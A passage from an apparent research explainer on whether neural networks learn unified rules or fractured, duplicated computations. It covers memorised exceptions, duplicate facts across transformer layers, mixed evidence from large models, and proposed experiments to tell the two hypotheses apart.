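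where $\rho$ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to zero for unrelated ones. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical value for unrelated inputs is about 0.01, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. The first term adds up over many examples and captures the rule. The second is tiny unless the input is one of the training examples, and then it is large. The model can therefore use it to correct its answer for a stored fact with little effect on new inputs.

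The balance between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ determines how well this works. In one case, 10 per cent of the labels were facts and there were about 2.2 training examples per dimension. With the best balance, the model recalled every fact and got 20.8 per cent of new inputs wrong, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible learner of the rule. When data is already plentiful, however, quadrupling the number of examples only halves the model's error, while it reduces the best possible learner's error to a quarter.

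Finding memorised answers in a model therefore doesn't show that it lacks a rule. Storing real exceptions one by one isn't fracture either, because no common principle connects them. The mathematical results cover only models with fixed features, but Farné and colleagues also trained deeper networks on photographs and found that learning the features made it easier to combine a rule with exceptions.

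### Why depth can lead to duplicates

A transformer can also store two copies of the same fact because its layers run in order. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the birth year of Barack's wife. By the time the model represents "Michelle", the lower layers have already run, so it can't use a birth year stored only there.

A model could save dimensions by keeping its variables separate and still store many facts twice. The factored world argument concerns the space that information takes up in the residual stream, but a second copy of a fact takes up weights in a different layer. Writing out the intermediate answer should reduce the need for a second copy, because "Michelle" then becomes part of the text and passes through the lower layers again.

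Other design choices could leave a model's computations better or worse organized. For example, Kumar and colleagues note that expert blocks might keep unrelated functions apart, but might also make several experts learn the same principle separately.

### What would decide between the hypotheses

The evidence from large models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly curves in models' representations of counts, days of the week and colours. They also cite a study in which GPT-5 became 18.3 per cent worse at following instructions after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, but the components OLMo-2-1B used for a single task became less consistent during pretraining. None of these findings shows how many times a model stores a given computation.

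Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of other topics, which seems a sensible starting expectation. A model is most likely to reuse a computation that it needs in many common contexts and at a similar depth. It is more likely to have separate copies if one of the contexts is rare, or if it needs the result at very different depths.

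To test this, a researcher could choose one computation, such as adding two small numbers, and study it in many contexts in a model with public training data. The data would show how common each context is. The two hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Test | If the model shares the computation | If the computation is fractured |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to do the step differently in one context | The change appears in the others | The change stays in that context |
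| Remove the parts that do the step in one context | The others suffer as well | The others are mostly unaffected |
| Compare common and rare contexts that the model handles equally well | The same parts do the step in both | Rare contexts more often have their own parts |

The last comparison matters most for the claim that fracture can go unnoticed in a model that performs well, because it holds performance constant. Entanglement has to be tested separately, for example by changing the kind of object in a sum and checking whether the representation of the total also changes.

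Negative results would need particular care, as the model with full attention shows. If a change made in one context has no effect in another, the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. The result supports fracture only if the researcher has found where the model does the step in each context and shown that changing the activations there has the expected effect in that context. Running the same tests on small transformers built to share a computation, and others built to duplicate it, would also help show how often the tests tell them apart.
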